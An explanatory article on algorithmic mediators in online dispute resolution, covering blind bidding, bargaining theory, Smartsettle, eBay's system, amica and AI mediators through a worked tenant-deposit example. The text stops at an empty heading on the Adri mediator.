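# Algorithmic mediators in online dispute resolution: when an accepted proposal works as an automated decision

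## How disputes end, and what an algorithmic mediator changes

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute wholly or partly through an online platform, in or out of court. The disputes are typically small, such as a parcel that never arrived, a refund the shop refuses, or a deposit the landlord keeps. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* quotes the United Nations' broad definition of ODR as a "mechanism for resolving disputes through the use of electronic communications" and similar technology. It covers ombudsmen, complaints boards, mediation and arbitration.

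On many platforms the software only carries messages and documents, and a person does any mediating or deciding. An algorithmic mediator is software that computes or writes the settlement itself and proposes it to the parties. It cannot impose the terms, but if both parties accept them, they normally have a contract, just as if they had negotiated the terms themselves. This can happen without a judge, arbitrator or human mediator ever looking at the dispute. The result can be described as a voluntary agreement or as an automated decision that both parties accepted. The description matters because data protection law has special rules for decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement.

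### From negotiation to judgment

Ways of ending a dispute differ in how much an outsider decides. In negotiation there is no outsider, and the parties or their lawyers trade offers until they settle or give up.

Mediation adds a third person. A facilitative mediator asks what each side needs and keeps the conversation going, but leaves the terms to the parties. The *Draft guidelines on mediation* from the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL) call this "assisted negotiation". UNCITRAL also drafts model rules for countries to adopt. Its model law on conciliation (2002) treats conciliation and mediation as the same thing and gives the conciliator no authority to impose a solution.

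When talks stall, the mediator may make a mediator's proposal, which is a figure or set of terms that each side accepts or rejects in confidence. If both accept, they have a deal. Otherwise, the mediator reports only that there is no deal, without revealing either side's answer, so neither side's bargaining position suffers. The SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee's *SDNY Mediator Tip Sheet* (2022), written for mediators at the federal trial court in Manhattan, treats the proposal as a last resort because mediation rests on the parties crafting their own outcome, and a proposal shifts that work to the mediator. The tip sheet describes the proposed number as "NOT an assessment of what the case is worth", only a reasoned estimate of where the case might settle now.

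Mediators can come to use proposals routinely rather than as a last resort. JAMS (2014), a large American provider of private mediation and arbitration, reported on a busy mediator who used them in about two-thirds of cases. One reason proposals work is that people are much less inclined to reject a compromise from a neutral third party than the same compromise from their opponent. Another is that lawyers had come to expect a proposal and held something back for it, so cases that would probably have settled without one reached an impasse first.

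The next step is non-binding evaluation, where the third party says how the dispute should come out and the parties remain free to ignore it. Some mediators also work this way. The evaluative mediator in the Ontario Bar Association's *Getting past impasse* recommends terms and may then try to persuade the parties to accept them. Both a mediator's proposal and an evaluation give the parties a number they can refuse, but the proposal is an estimate of what both parties will accept, while the evaluation is an estimate of what they are entitled to. The two numbers can be very different, and a party who sees one on a screen may not know which it is.

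Adjudication, at the top of the scale, is a decision by a judge or arbitrator that binds the parties whether or not they like it. Arbitration still starts from consent. US Supreme Court precedents, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* summarises them, describe a written contract, consent and a private process before a neutral third party. The parties consent to the process, but the result does not require the loser's agreement. A court does not need consent even to the process, because one side can sue and the other has to answer.

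AI is also used at this end of the scale, but with human oversight. In the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, software analyses the documents and drafts an award, then a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues it. One scholar interviewed by Bloomberg Government questioned whether US law would enforce an award that no human had signed off. Lower down the scale, where an outcome binds the parties because they accept it, it is much easier to leave the human out.

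An algorithmic mediator's suggestion is similar in form to a mediator's proposal, because the parties decide whether to accept it. But a human mediator who makes a proposal at that Manhattan court has usually spent hours with the parties and their lawyers, has asked whether they want a proposal at all, and can explain the figure if someone asks. Software can make a proposal without any of this, depending on how the platform's designers built it.

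### From blind bidding to language models

The first law-review articles, conference and funded projects on online dispute resolution (ODR) all date from 1996, according to Ethan Katsh's history in *ODR*. Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, ran the experiment that made the field well known. In March 1999 eBay put a link to his dispute service on its site, and about 200 disputes came in over two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. eBay then passed the work to a start-up, SquareTrade, whose human mediators helped buyers and sellers talk and would recommend an outcome if asked.

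Other start-ups of the time did not use a mediator. The founders of one, Cybersettle, had applied in August 1998 for a patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, on what became known as blind bidding. Each side enters a secret figure, and the software settles the case if the figures are close enough. Ramasastry (2000), in *Online Alternative Dispute Resolution*, noted that parties on a rival site, clickNsettle, had to agree to be bound by any settlement the system reached. Most of the start-ups from the 1999–2000 internet bubble soon disappeared.

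eBay took its dispute system in-house in 2003 and hired Colin Rule to run it. Rule (2017) explains in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* that even a thousand skilled mediators could not have kept up with tens of millions of disputes a year, so software did nearly all the work and people stepped in only by exception. Katsh and a co-author had already named this use of technology the "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the human neutral. By 2014, more than 90% of eBay's 60 million annual disputes were handled without human intervention, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024). Katsh guessed in an interview, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, that the original 200 disputes had taken more human effort. When buyer and seller could not agree, eBay and its payment company PayPal decided the case, so that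 last stage was close to adjudication.

In 2010, UNCITRAL began work on global rules for small cross-border disputes. The process would start with negotiation, move to settlement talks with a neutral third party, and then go to a final stage. Members could not agree on whether that final stage should bind consumers. UNCITRAL's *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016) is a non-binding description of the process that leaves the question open.

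The European Union opened its own platform the same year. Consumers could use it to ask a trader to go to an ADR body, meaning an organisation that offers arbitration, mediation or an ombudsman scheme as an alternative to court, but the platform did not resolve disputes itself. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024) shut it down because so few visits led to a case. The regulation reports that two to three million people visited each year, but only a minority filed a complaint, and traders answered 2% of those complaints positively, leaving about 200 cases a year for the whole Union. The platform stopped taking complaints in March 2025 and closed on 20 July 2025. The European Commission was to build a replacement tool with machine translation, but *Reforming Consumer Alternative Dispute Resolution in the EU* (Saidova, 2025) notes that the tool did not yet exist in November 2025. Some American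 courts closed their ODR programmes too, and the Resolution Systems Institute lists lack of participation among the causes, although other courts keep adopting them.

So the difficulty was often getting the other side to take part at all. eBay had less of this problem because it could decide a case without the seller's cooperation, which a platform that needs both sides to accept cannot do.

A language model can read two free-text accounts of a dispute and write settlement terms, whereas a blind-bidding site could only compare two numbers. In an early example reported by Colorado Lawyer, ChatGPT suggested $275,000 for a landlord-tenant case that a human mediator had settled at $270,000, though one anecdote proves little. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) reports that the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai launched a test version of Adri,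 an AI mediator, in March 2025 and a rebuilt version in January 2026. The rebuilt version costs $299 per mediation and is aimed at two-party disputes under $25,000. Adri opens with its own proposal, a step the Manhattan tip sheet reserves for the very end.

The test version of Adri involved no humans in the mediation. Users said they would be more comfortable with a person in the process, and the company now sells Adri to mediation providers, who can watch each case and step in but don't have to. In Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, the founder, Renee Jackson, describes a provider with hundreds of cases and advises leaving alone the ones that are going smoothly. Cases in which both sides quickly accept are among the smoothest, so a person is least likely to have read them.

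International standards may not cover the complaint systems inside marketplaces soon. In January 2026, experts advising UNCITRAL recommended that it work on dedicated dispute platforms and on the online administration of ordinary arbitration and mediation, but leave marketplace systems aside because consumer protection was too sensitive a subject. UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026) acknowledges that these systems are widely used and rely on tools such as automated recommendations.

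### A withheld deposit

In an invented example, a tenant moves out and the landlord keeps the deposit. On the true facts, a court would probably award the tenant 1,300 euros. This probable award is the legal benchmark against which a settlement can be judged.

The tenant cannot simply collect 1,300 euros, though. She has a 75% chance of proving her case, and bringing it would cost her 400 euros in money and time that she will not get back. The question the SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee wants each party to ask is whether they are better off settling for this amount now or litigating, with all the uncertainty that brings. For her, suing is worth

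0.75 × 1,300 − 400 = 575 euros.

This is her reservation value, the worst settlement she would still prefer to no settlement. The method is ordinary. JAMS's *Understanding and Presenting a Mediator's Proposal* tells lawyers to take clients through the same factors (likely outcome, risk, cost). Kluwer Mediation Blog's *AI Can Now Resolve Commercial Disputes* (2025) reports that GPT-3, an early language model, once produced an expected-value calculation of this kind unprompted.

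The landlord makes a similar estimate from the other side. If the tenant sues, he expects to lose 975 euros on average (75% of 1,300) and to spend another 200 on his defence. But he thinks there is only a 60% chance that she will sue at all. Refusing to settle therefore costs him

0.6 × (975 + 200) = 705 euros,

and that is the most he would pay to be rid of the matter.

The bargaining range, meaning all the settlements that both parties prefer to no deal, runs from 575 to 705 euros. Its midpoint, 640 euros, is about half of what the landlord owes, even though it sounds fair because it leaves each party 65 euros better off than without a deal.

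More than a third of the 660-euro gap comes from the landlord's guess that the tenant may not sue. If he were certain she would, he would pay up to 1,175 euros, and the midpoint would rise to 875. His doubt costs her 235 euros, a loss unrelated to who is right about the deposit. Splitting the range more generously could not make up this loss, because the whole range lies below 975 euros, the court award discounted for the risk of losing. Software that looks only for terms both sides will accept cannot get her more than 705.

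The range is also fragile. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients who consult AI come away with unrealistic expectations of their claims. If the tenant believed her chance of winning was 95%, her reservation value would be 835 euros and the range would disappear, even with the same deposit and evidence. The range also disappears if the landlord puts the chance of a lawsuit below about 49%. An algorithmic mediator can't observe these numbers directly, so it has to ask for them, infer them, or make a proposal and see how the parties react.

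Suppose it arrives at 640 anyway. The tenant compares that figure with 575, and the landlord compares it with 705. Neither chose the figure, and nobody has compared it with 1,300. If both click "accept", it is unclear who decided the outcome.

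## Proposals computed from the parties' own figures

The simplest way for software to arrive at 640 euros is to ask the tenant and the landlord for one number each and take the average. This rule doesn't require the lease, photographs of the flat or any knowledge of tenancy law. Several algorithmic mediators use only what the parties type in, and economists had worked out much of what such rules can and can't achieve years before anyone put one online.

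### Blind bidding step by step

Cybersettle's patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, describes the procedure in detail.

1. The defendant's insurer enters the case, and the software sends the claimant's lawyer an invitation. Both sides agree in advance on the test for a match and on the formula that will fix the amount. The insurer can propose these terms for the claimant to agree to.
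2. Over a set period, for example 30 days, the claimant enters three demands and the defendant three offers. Neither side sees the other's figures.
3. The software compares the first demand with the first offer, the second with the second, and so on.
4. A round settles the case if the offer reaches an agreed percentage of the demand, or if the gap is smaller than an agreed sum, such as $10,000. The amount is the midpoint.
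5. If the round fails, the software permanently deletes both figures.

In an example from the patent, the agreed percentage is 80%, and in the third round the claimant demands $100,000 against an offer of $80,000. The case settles at $90,000, midway between the two, although neither party proposed that figure. They accepted the formula before they knew what figure it would produce, which leaves some doubt about how much they really consented to. LawNext (2005) described a rival site, The Courthouse Steps, where each party could choose between making a plain cash offer and offering to split the difference.

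In the deposit dispute, the tenant will take no less than 575 euros and the landlord will pay no more than 705. Suppose she demands 600 and he offers 680. Because his offer is higher than her demand, the software settles the case at 640, the midpoint.

Now suppose both hold out for a better deal, and she demands 720 euros while he offers 560. Under an 80% test he would have to offer at least 576, so the round fails by 16 euros, although any figure between 575 and 705 would have suited them both. Under a 70% test he would have to offer only 504, so the same two bids settle the case, again at 640.

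The looser test is meant to let cases settle despite inflated demands, but it also gives careful people a reason to inflate theirs, because an honest bid can settle for less than the bidder would accept. If the tenant demands 600 euros under the 70% test and the landlord offers 430, the case settles at 515. That is 60 euros below the least she would take, and she has already agreed to be bound. To rule out a settlement below 575, she has to demand at least 677.

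### Why both sides shade their bids

Shading means demanding more than the least you would take, or offering less than the most you would pay. It is rational even under the strict rule, where a case settles only if the offer is at least as high as the demand.

Take the tenant, starting from an honest demand of 575. If she raises it by 10 euros and the case still settles, the midpoint rises by 5. The only deals she loses are those where the landlord offered between 575 and 585, and they were worth at most 5 euros to her. A little shading therefore costs next to nothing. The more she shades, the more valuable the deals she puts at risk, so at some point she should stop. If she thinks his offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 500 and 700, her best demand *d* solves

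(700 − *d*)/2 = *d* − 575,

which gives about 617 euros. The left side is what she gains from a slightly higher demand when the case settles anyway, and the right side is what she loses when it doesn't. The landlord can do the same sum in the other direction.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed what happens when both sides reason like this. In their model a seller and a buyer submit sealed prices, and they trade at a price between the two if the buyer's is at least as high. (The tenant is in effect selling her claim, and the landlord is buying his way out of it.) In the standard example the price is the midpoint. Each side knows its own value, and the values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There is then an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change given the other's, in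 which a seller with value *s* and a buyer with value *b* submit

seller's price = 2*s*/3 + 1/4

buyer's price = 2*b*/3 + 1/12.

We can check the seller's half by assuming the buyer follows this strategy, which spreads his bids evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. The seller then faces the same problem as the tenant, (3/4 − *p*)/2 = *p* − *s*, which gives *p* = 2*s*/3 + 1/4.

The parties trade only if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, which in this equilibrium means *b* − *s* ≥ 1/4. A worthwhile trade exists half the time, but the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by 1/4 or more only 9/32 of the time, so about 44% of worthwhile trades fail. These are the least valuable trades, so the share of gains lost is smaller. The average gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place. The parties therefore realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

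If the scale from 0 to 1 represents 0 to 1,000 euros in the deposit dispute, the tenant would demand 633 euros and the landlord would offer 553. The case would not settle, because their bargaining range is 130 euros wide and settlement in this equilibrium requires a range of at least 250. The 84% average is therefore little help to parties whose range is this narrow.

Real bidders behave roughly as the model predicts. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large part of the available gains, and their bids resembled the straight-line strategies. The fit was also good in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), where the bid functions came from 50 rounds of bargaining. Repeat players such as large landlords and insurers get that much practice, unlike a tenant with one deposit.

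The same bidding rule has infinitely many other equilibria, according to *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), and in the worst of them the parties realise none of the gains. Paying people to be honest may not help much. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, participants kept shading their bids even when a bonus for settling made truthful bidding their best strategy.

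### Whether a better rule could stop the shading

A cleverer formula can't solve the problem completely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer and one seller whose values are private and independent, in the usual case where neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. They proved that no rule can have all of the following properties:

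- nobody expects to lose by taking part
- the payments balance, so no outsider has to put money in
- each party does best by reporting its value honestly
- trade happens whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, though a platform could get round it by paying people to settle. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no unsubsidised rule can exceed 27/32 in the uniform example, so the midpoint rule is already optimal there, even though the parties shade their figures.

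Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) point out in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* that the impossibility disappears if an outsider fixes the price and the only aim is to make the deals that both sides want at that price. A tenant who can only say yes or no to 640 has no reason to lie, which is an advantage of a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal over bidding. But the figure is hard to choose, and a proposal of 750 would fail even though the parties could have agreed on a different one. The impossibility also returns, even at fixed prices, when the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods. Economists are still working out the exceptions, and Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study when efficient trade is possible with just two assets.

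The theorem may also not fit lawsuits very well. It assumes that what the seller knows has no bearing on what the deal is worth to the buyer. That is roughly true of the tenant's 400 euros of trouble and expense, but not of her evidence. If she has dated photographs of a spotless flat, her claim is worth more to her and is also more dangerous to him. Economists call this a common value, and Gertner and Miller (1994), in *Settlement Escrows*, say it is why the theorem does not apply to bargaining before trial. But they expect common values to make delays in settling longer, because every concession reveals something about the strength of the case.

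### Keeping failed offers secret

Suppose the tenant tells the landlord openly that she would take 600 euros. He may conclude that she doesn't really want to go to court. If his estimate of the chance that she will sue drops from 60% to 50%, the most he will pay drops from 705 euros to 587.50, and he rejects her demand for 600, which he would otherwise have accepted. If she expects this, she will open at 1,300 euros and wait.

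Gertner and Miller proposed a settlement escrow to deal with this, four years before Cybersettle's founders applied for their patent. Each side can send a sealed offer to a neutral agent, who could be the clerk of the court. If the offers cross, the case settles at the midpoint. If they don't, the agent reveals nothing, not even that it received an offer. Ordinary negotiation continues alongside, so a party can keep making tough demands openly while it bids realistically in the escrow.

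The escrow reduces the leak of information between the parties but does not stop it. A landlord who makes a very low offer learns nothing from the agent's silence, because no tenant would have accepted it. If he makes a serious offer, he can infer from the silence that the tenant demanded more, and he will suspect that her case is strong. His suspicion helps her in the talks that follow, so each side still has some reason to hold back a serious figure.

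In Gertner and Miller's formal model, both sides know that the defendant is liable, but only the plaintiff knows how large her damages are. The defendant knows only the range. The plaintiff can make a demand, the defendant can answer with a counter-offer, and each rejection costs both sides money. With an escrow before the first demand, more cases settle and they settle sooner. The expected settlement is also at least as close to the true damages as it would be without one. The escrow doesn't help parties who disagree about the case and know each other's opinions. It might also encourage some people to sue just to extract an offer, though Gertner and Miller expect this effect to be small.

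In *Settlement escrows*, Babcock and Landeo (2004) tested the idea in a laboratory version of Gertner and Miller's bargaining model, varying the uncertainty and whether there was an escrow. Where one side knew more than the other, the escrow made settlement significantly more frequent. It also significantly improved the quality of the outcomes, measured as the settlement's percentage of the true damage. The experimenters knew the true damage because it was part of their design, but a platform that runs an escrow for real disputes does not know it and so cannot measure quality this way.

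Secret bids don't help much with sincere overconfidence either. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a 1995 experiment in which pairs of students read the same file about a road accident, with a claim for $100,000 in play money. The students didn't know that a real judge had already put the award at $30,560. They had six five-minute rounds to talk face to face. At the end of each round, both submitted a figure simultaneously, with settlement at the midpoint if the figures crossed and a $5,000 cost if they didn't. Some students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. Although they all had the same evidence and bidding rule, those who knew their side from the start had more self-serving ideas of a fair settlement, took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

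### Several issues at once

Most disputes involve more than one number, so software may be able to do better than splitting a sum of money. The usual starting point is a rule that John Nash published in 1950. For each possible deal, the rule multiplies the two parties' gains compared with having no deal, then selects the deal with the largest product. Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. No other deal is better for both parties, parties in identical positions get identical gains, changing the units in which either party measures satisfaction doesn't change the result, and removing deals that the rule wouldn't have selected doesn't change it either.

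When only money is at stake and the parties care only about the expected amount, this again gives the midpoint. For the deposit, the product (*x* − 575)(705 − *x*) is largest at *x* = 640, where it equals 65 × 65 = 4,225.

Suppose the tenant also wants a reference letter for her next landlord. She values it at 100 euros, and her current landlord values the effort of writing it at 10 euros. With the letter included, she would accept as little as 475 euros in cash and he would pay up to 695. The best deal is the letter plus 585 euros, which leaves each of them 110 euros better off instead of 65. Mediators ask people what they need because they hope to find trades like this one.

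But the software relies on the tenant to state what the letter is worth to her. If she says 20 euros instead of 100, her stated minimum becomes 555, the cash payment rises to 625, and she still gets the letter. The solution is also only as fair as the parties' alternatives. A tenant who would find court 100 euros more costly has a minimum of 475 in the original money-only dispute, and Nash's solution gives her 590, which is 50 euros less on the same deposit.

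Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed in the 1990s, is a method for dividing up property. Each party spreads 100 points over the items. Suppose a separating couple, A and B, do this as follows:

| Item | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | 60 | 45 |
| Car | 30 | 35 |
| Furniture | 10 | 20 |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. A gets the lease, worth 60 points to A, and B gets the car and the furniture, worth 55 points to B. A is ahead, so the method moves something from A to B until they are level. When there is a choice, it starts with the item whose values to the two parties are closest in ratio. Here A has only the lease. If a fraction *x* of it moves to B,

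60(1 − *x*) = 55 + 45*x*,

so *x* = 1/21. A keeps 20/21 of the lease and B gets the rest, perhaps as 17 days' use of the flat a year or as a payment. Each now holds 57.1 points by their own valuation. Neither would want to swap, and no other division would make one of them better off without hurting the other.

This assumes that both told the truth. People who have lived together know each other's tastes well, and if A can guess B's points, A can report 47, 34 and 19. A still wins the lease but appears to value it much less, and so seems to be behind. The method moves 8/69 of the car from B to A to make up the difference. By their true values, A ends up with 63.5 points and B with 50.9. B can do something similar by reporting 58, 31 and 11.

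| | A's true points | B's true points |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Only A misreports | 63.5 | 50.9 |
| Only B misreports | 50.8 | 61.9 |
| Both misreport | 42.9 | 42.9 |

When both misreport, B gets most of the lease and A gets the car and the furniture, so each ends up with the things the other wanted more. The software still rates the division as exactly equal, because it can only check the points they entered.

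Even honest points can produce a division that differs from a court's. If the car was a present from B's parents, a court might well leave it with B before dividing anything, but Adjusted Winner counts it as 35 points of B's share. In Family Winner, a related tool from Victoria University in Melbourne, separating spouses also spread points over their property. According to infolaw's *Smart settlement*, it awards items in stages and gives extra points to whoever lost the previous item, so that the gains balance out.

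Smartsettle Infinity, from the Canadian company iCan Systems, handles larger negotiations with more parties. The parties submit whole packages of terms and say how important each term is to them, and the software suggests packages of its own. If both sides accept the same package, another algorithm looks for changes that would leave them better off. The parties decide at the outset whether a settlement will bind them. According to infolaw, a party can also disguise its own package as a suggestion from the software, so that the other side won't reject it just because it came from an opponent. A user who sees a suggestion therefore can't be sure that the software computed it.

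### Smartsettle ONE and the English case of 2019

Smartsettle ONE is the company's simpler product, for two parties arguing over a single sum. *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE™* (Thiessen and Holt, 2017), an article for insurers by iCan's president and its product chief, describes the method. Its example adapts a real disability claim in which the insurer stopped paying $1,200 a month after two years. The unpaid benefits, past and future, were worth $97,289.

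The parties first agree on the full text of a settlement with only the amount left blank. Each then has two flags to move along a bar from $0 to $100,000, one that the other side can see and one that it can't. In the first session the claimant's hidden flag is at $55,000 and the insurer's is at $40,000, so there is no deal, and neither learns the other's figure. In the second session the claimant comes down to $48,000 and the insurer goes up to $54,000. The bids now overlap, and the software sets the amount with a weighted average,

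(*T*c × *A*c + *T*i × *A*i) / (*T*c + *T*i),

where *A*c and *A*i are the final hidden bids of the claimant and the insurer, and *T*c and *T*i are the sizes of their last moves. Here that is (7,000 × 48,000 + 14,000 × 54,000) / 21,000 = $52,000.

A plain midpoint would have been $51,000. The extra $1,000 rewards the claimant for making a reasonable bid early and is meant to discourage the shading that an even split invites. But the simplified formula that Thiessen and Holt give measures only who moved less at the end, so it can reward a party for refusing to move. In the deposit dispute, if the landlord's hidden bid rises from 560 to 680 euros, a tenant who starts at 640 and comes down to 600 gets 660. A tenant who starts at 670 and stays there gets the full 680, though she takes a bigger risk of no deal.

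If a gap remains, the software asks each side how much further it would stretch. If the bids are $45,000 and $55,000 and each side would stretch by $5,000, the case settles at $50,000. The company was also developing a last step in which three human experts independently give their opinion of a fair amount. The outcome is halfway between the middle opinion and the bid of whichever party came closer to it. The experts don't see the hidden bids, but they have to choose from a range centred on the gap between them, so what the parties have already conceded limits what the experts can call fair.

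The formula does not include the $97,289. The claimant's entitlement to it depended on whether she was still totally disabled, which neither the flags nor the weights measure. The insurer's side can run automatically. Thiessen and Holt list the chance to settle claims "at amounts lower than what was historically experienced" among the advantages for insurers. They attribute this to a more cooperative process, and they may well be right, but claimants who settle early for less than they were owed would produce the same saving.

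The tool became known through a small claim in England in February 2019. A trainer was suing a client for about £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course. The case had spent three months in the court service's online money claims pilot, a telephone mediation had failed, and the court had fixed a hearing date. Neither party had a lawyer. Graham Ross, a lawyer and mediator, set them up with Smartsettle ONE, and after a short explanation and one practice round they settled within an hour. The claimant said she had doubted anything so simple would work and was delighted with the result.

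Nearly everything known about the case comes from Ross, who wrote the infolaw account and offers the software for trial or licence. In Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case*, he mentions that he worked with the Smartsettle team. Unlike that headline, the Law Gazette reported the "first" as Ross's claim. Ross told Law360 that it was hard to be definite about being first, but that nobody had challenged it. There is no reason to doubt that the case settled quickly after other methods had failed. But it is one case, chosen by someone with an interest in the product, and none of these reports quotes the client who was being sued.

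The reports also leave out the amount of the settlement and whether the client owed the fees. The software did not take into account whether the fees were owed. The bar on the screen ran from zero to the sum claimed, and the method looks for a figure on it that both people will accept. The same movements of the flags would have produced the same settlement whether the client owed the whole £2,000 or owed nothing because the course never took place.

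## Proposals built from rules, past cases and language models

Software needs more than the parties' figures to distinguish a client who owes the whole £2,000 from one who owes nothing. Some designers have written rules for it to apply, others have given it the results of past cases, and the newest systems read what the parties write about their dispute. All of these systems base their proposals at least partly on what happened, but the proposals aren't necessarily closer to what a court would award.

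### Fixed rules at eBay and PayPal

In the 1970s and 1980s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built a rule-based program to help settle product liability claims in California. *Putting the Artificial Intelligence in Alternative Dispute Resolution* (Abbott and Elliott, 2023) describes how the program's developers modelled the way litigators and insurance adjusters reasoned about invented disputes, then turned that reasoning into if-then rules. The prototype needed several thousand rules for one narrow field. Users could see which rules had led to a conclusion, but vague legal terms such as "reasonable" and "foreseeable" were hard to turn into rules. In the deposit dispute, a rule could easily check whether the tenant returned the keys on time, but it would be hard to write one that decides whether a scratched floor is ordinary wear.

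eBay and PayPal mostly avoided vague terms by asking simple questions. Nearly all complaints about goods were that the item never arrived or that it differed from the listing. As Rule explains, the buyer picked the problem from a series of forms and the software wrote the opening message. Buyers got no box for free text at this stage, because angry first messages tended to spoil the whole exchange. Buyer and seller then tried to reach an agreement, and either of them could end the talks and ask for a decision.

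At that point the process changed from mediation to a decision by eBay. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes how eBay staff reviewed the case and told the buyer within 48 hours whether it qualified for a refund of the price and original postage, which was the most a buyer could get. In the paper's example, a defective phone battery burns the buyer's house and family, and eBay's process covers only the price of the phone. By 2015 algorithms also made some of the decisions, and eBay said they followed the same process as its customer service staff (ChannelX, *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*, 2015). The seller could not turn down a decision, whether staff or an algorithm made it.

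People often cite eBay as proof that software can settle disputes on a huge scale. *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), a set of slides presented in Washington on 1 November, already contains the usual figures of 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them settled without human help. These figures are therefore sixteen years old, and they come from the person in charge of the system.

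They also include many disputes that needed hardly any judgment. When the winner of an auction didn't pay, the seller could report an unpaid item, mainly to get back eBay's fee of one or two per cent of the price. The buyer had seven days to answer that he had paid, would pay or no longer wanted the item. A dissatisfied seller could give the buyer a "strike", and eBay suspended buyers who collected too many strikes too quickly. Del Duca and colleagues put the number of these disputes at tens of millions a year, so they must account for a large part of the 90%.

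eBay even automated most appeals, granting every buyer's first appeal against a strike without reading it and without telling buyers it did so. According to Rule, 98% of appeals were first appeals, so staff had to read only a few thousand a year. This was a sensible way to handle millions of small, similar complaints, but it is weak evidence that software can find fair terms when two people disagree about the facts.

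### Models of past outcomes

Rules work poorly in areas such as family property, where the law lists the factors a judge should consider but leaves the judge to weigh them. A system can instead infer the weights from past cases. In the 1990s the Australian researchers Andrew Stranieri and John Zeleznikow and their colleagues built Split-Up, which combined rules with neural networks trained on Family Court judgments. It predicted what percentage of the property a judge would give each spouse.

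Family Winner, the tool in which spouses spread points over their property, could award a car to the spouse who wanted it more. Split-Up might put one spouse's share at 55%, but it did not consider such preferences. Family Winner, however, could not determine whether a spouse's total share was what a court would order. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) classes Family Winner among game-theoretic systems and lists forecasts of court outcomes as a separate approach.

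Prediction from past cases can be accurate when many similar cases exist. Abbott and Elliott mention a 2017 contest to predict the outcomes of 775 complaints to a financial ombudsman, in which a system developed by Cambridge researchers was right 87% of the time, compared with 62% for 100 experienced lawyers. They also point out that most private settlements are confidential, so developers rarely have a representative set to learn from.

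A government-backed Australian service, amica, now offers separating couples such a forecast as a proposal. According to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *amica*, the service started in June 2020. National Legal Aid and South Australia's Legal Services Commission set it up with the department's funding.

1. The couple enter their property, debts, incomes and pensions, the length of the relationship, and who cares for the children. They have to agree on statements of what they own and what each contributed, and can upload documents as proof.
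2. The software calculates a percentage for each of them. In the sample screen on amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property*, the user would receive 45%, or $450,000, and the former partner 55%.
3. The user can accept the split and send it to the other partner, or change it and explain why.
4. Once both agree on the percentages, they decide who gets which item.
5. The couple can download a written agreement. If they want a court order to confirm it, amica fills in the application.

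The sample screen has a button for accepting the suggested division. According to the text beside it, accepting "will move this division split to the consent order", so the proposed figure can go into the court papers unchanged.

It is less clear what the figure estimates. The same amica page refers both to what a court would consider and to "how lawyers would handle a case like yours". At the launch, Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets* reported that the software also considered the agreements similar couples commonly reached. In Dudley-Nicholson's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce*, Jake Bonnici of the Legal Services Commission said the software draws on family court decisions to work out a likely settlement.

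A typical settlement can differ widely from a court award. A model trained on court awards in cases like the deposit dispute would suggest about 1,300 euros. A model trained on what such tenants accepted might suggest 640, because those settlements include the discount tenants gave to avoid going to court. Both could be accurate predictions, one of the award and the other of the settlement. If separating couples usually include one spouse who accepts less because they are in a hurry or short of money, a model trained on their settlements will reproduce that discount.

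amica has more protection against errors than most such tools. Its developers built in 1,300 scenarios based on family court cases, legal aid lawyers tested it, and lawyers check the proposed divisions, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Online tool helps thousands of amicably separating couples, Australian attorney-general shares*. If a lawyer finds that the calculation is out by "a certain percentage", Bonnici said, the service tells both partners within a couple of days. He didn't say what the percentage was. The software also stops either partner from claiming much more than it recommends. This protects the other partner when the recommendation is right, but holds back someone with an unusually strong case when it is wrong.

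In August 2024 Dudley-Nicholson reported that couples had used amica for 10,200 matters, including 2,200 property divisions and 415 consent orders. There was fewer than one consent order for every five property divisions, so many couples may have stopped at an agreement that no court had seen, although some could have applied for an order another way. The government has since put the total at more than 17,000 couples. According to The Lawyer Mag, viewing the proposed division is initially free, a written agreement costs A$297 and draft consent orders A$990, with reductions for people on low incomes.

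The government says amica does not suit cases of family violence, and a department official told a Senate inquiry that it is not meant for complicated finances. For people who can't work through it with a former partner, the Legal Services Commission of South Australia offers amicaone, a version that one person can use alone. It estimates the split from that person's information, so the estimate leaves out any bank account they don't know about.

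### Adri, stage by stage

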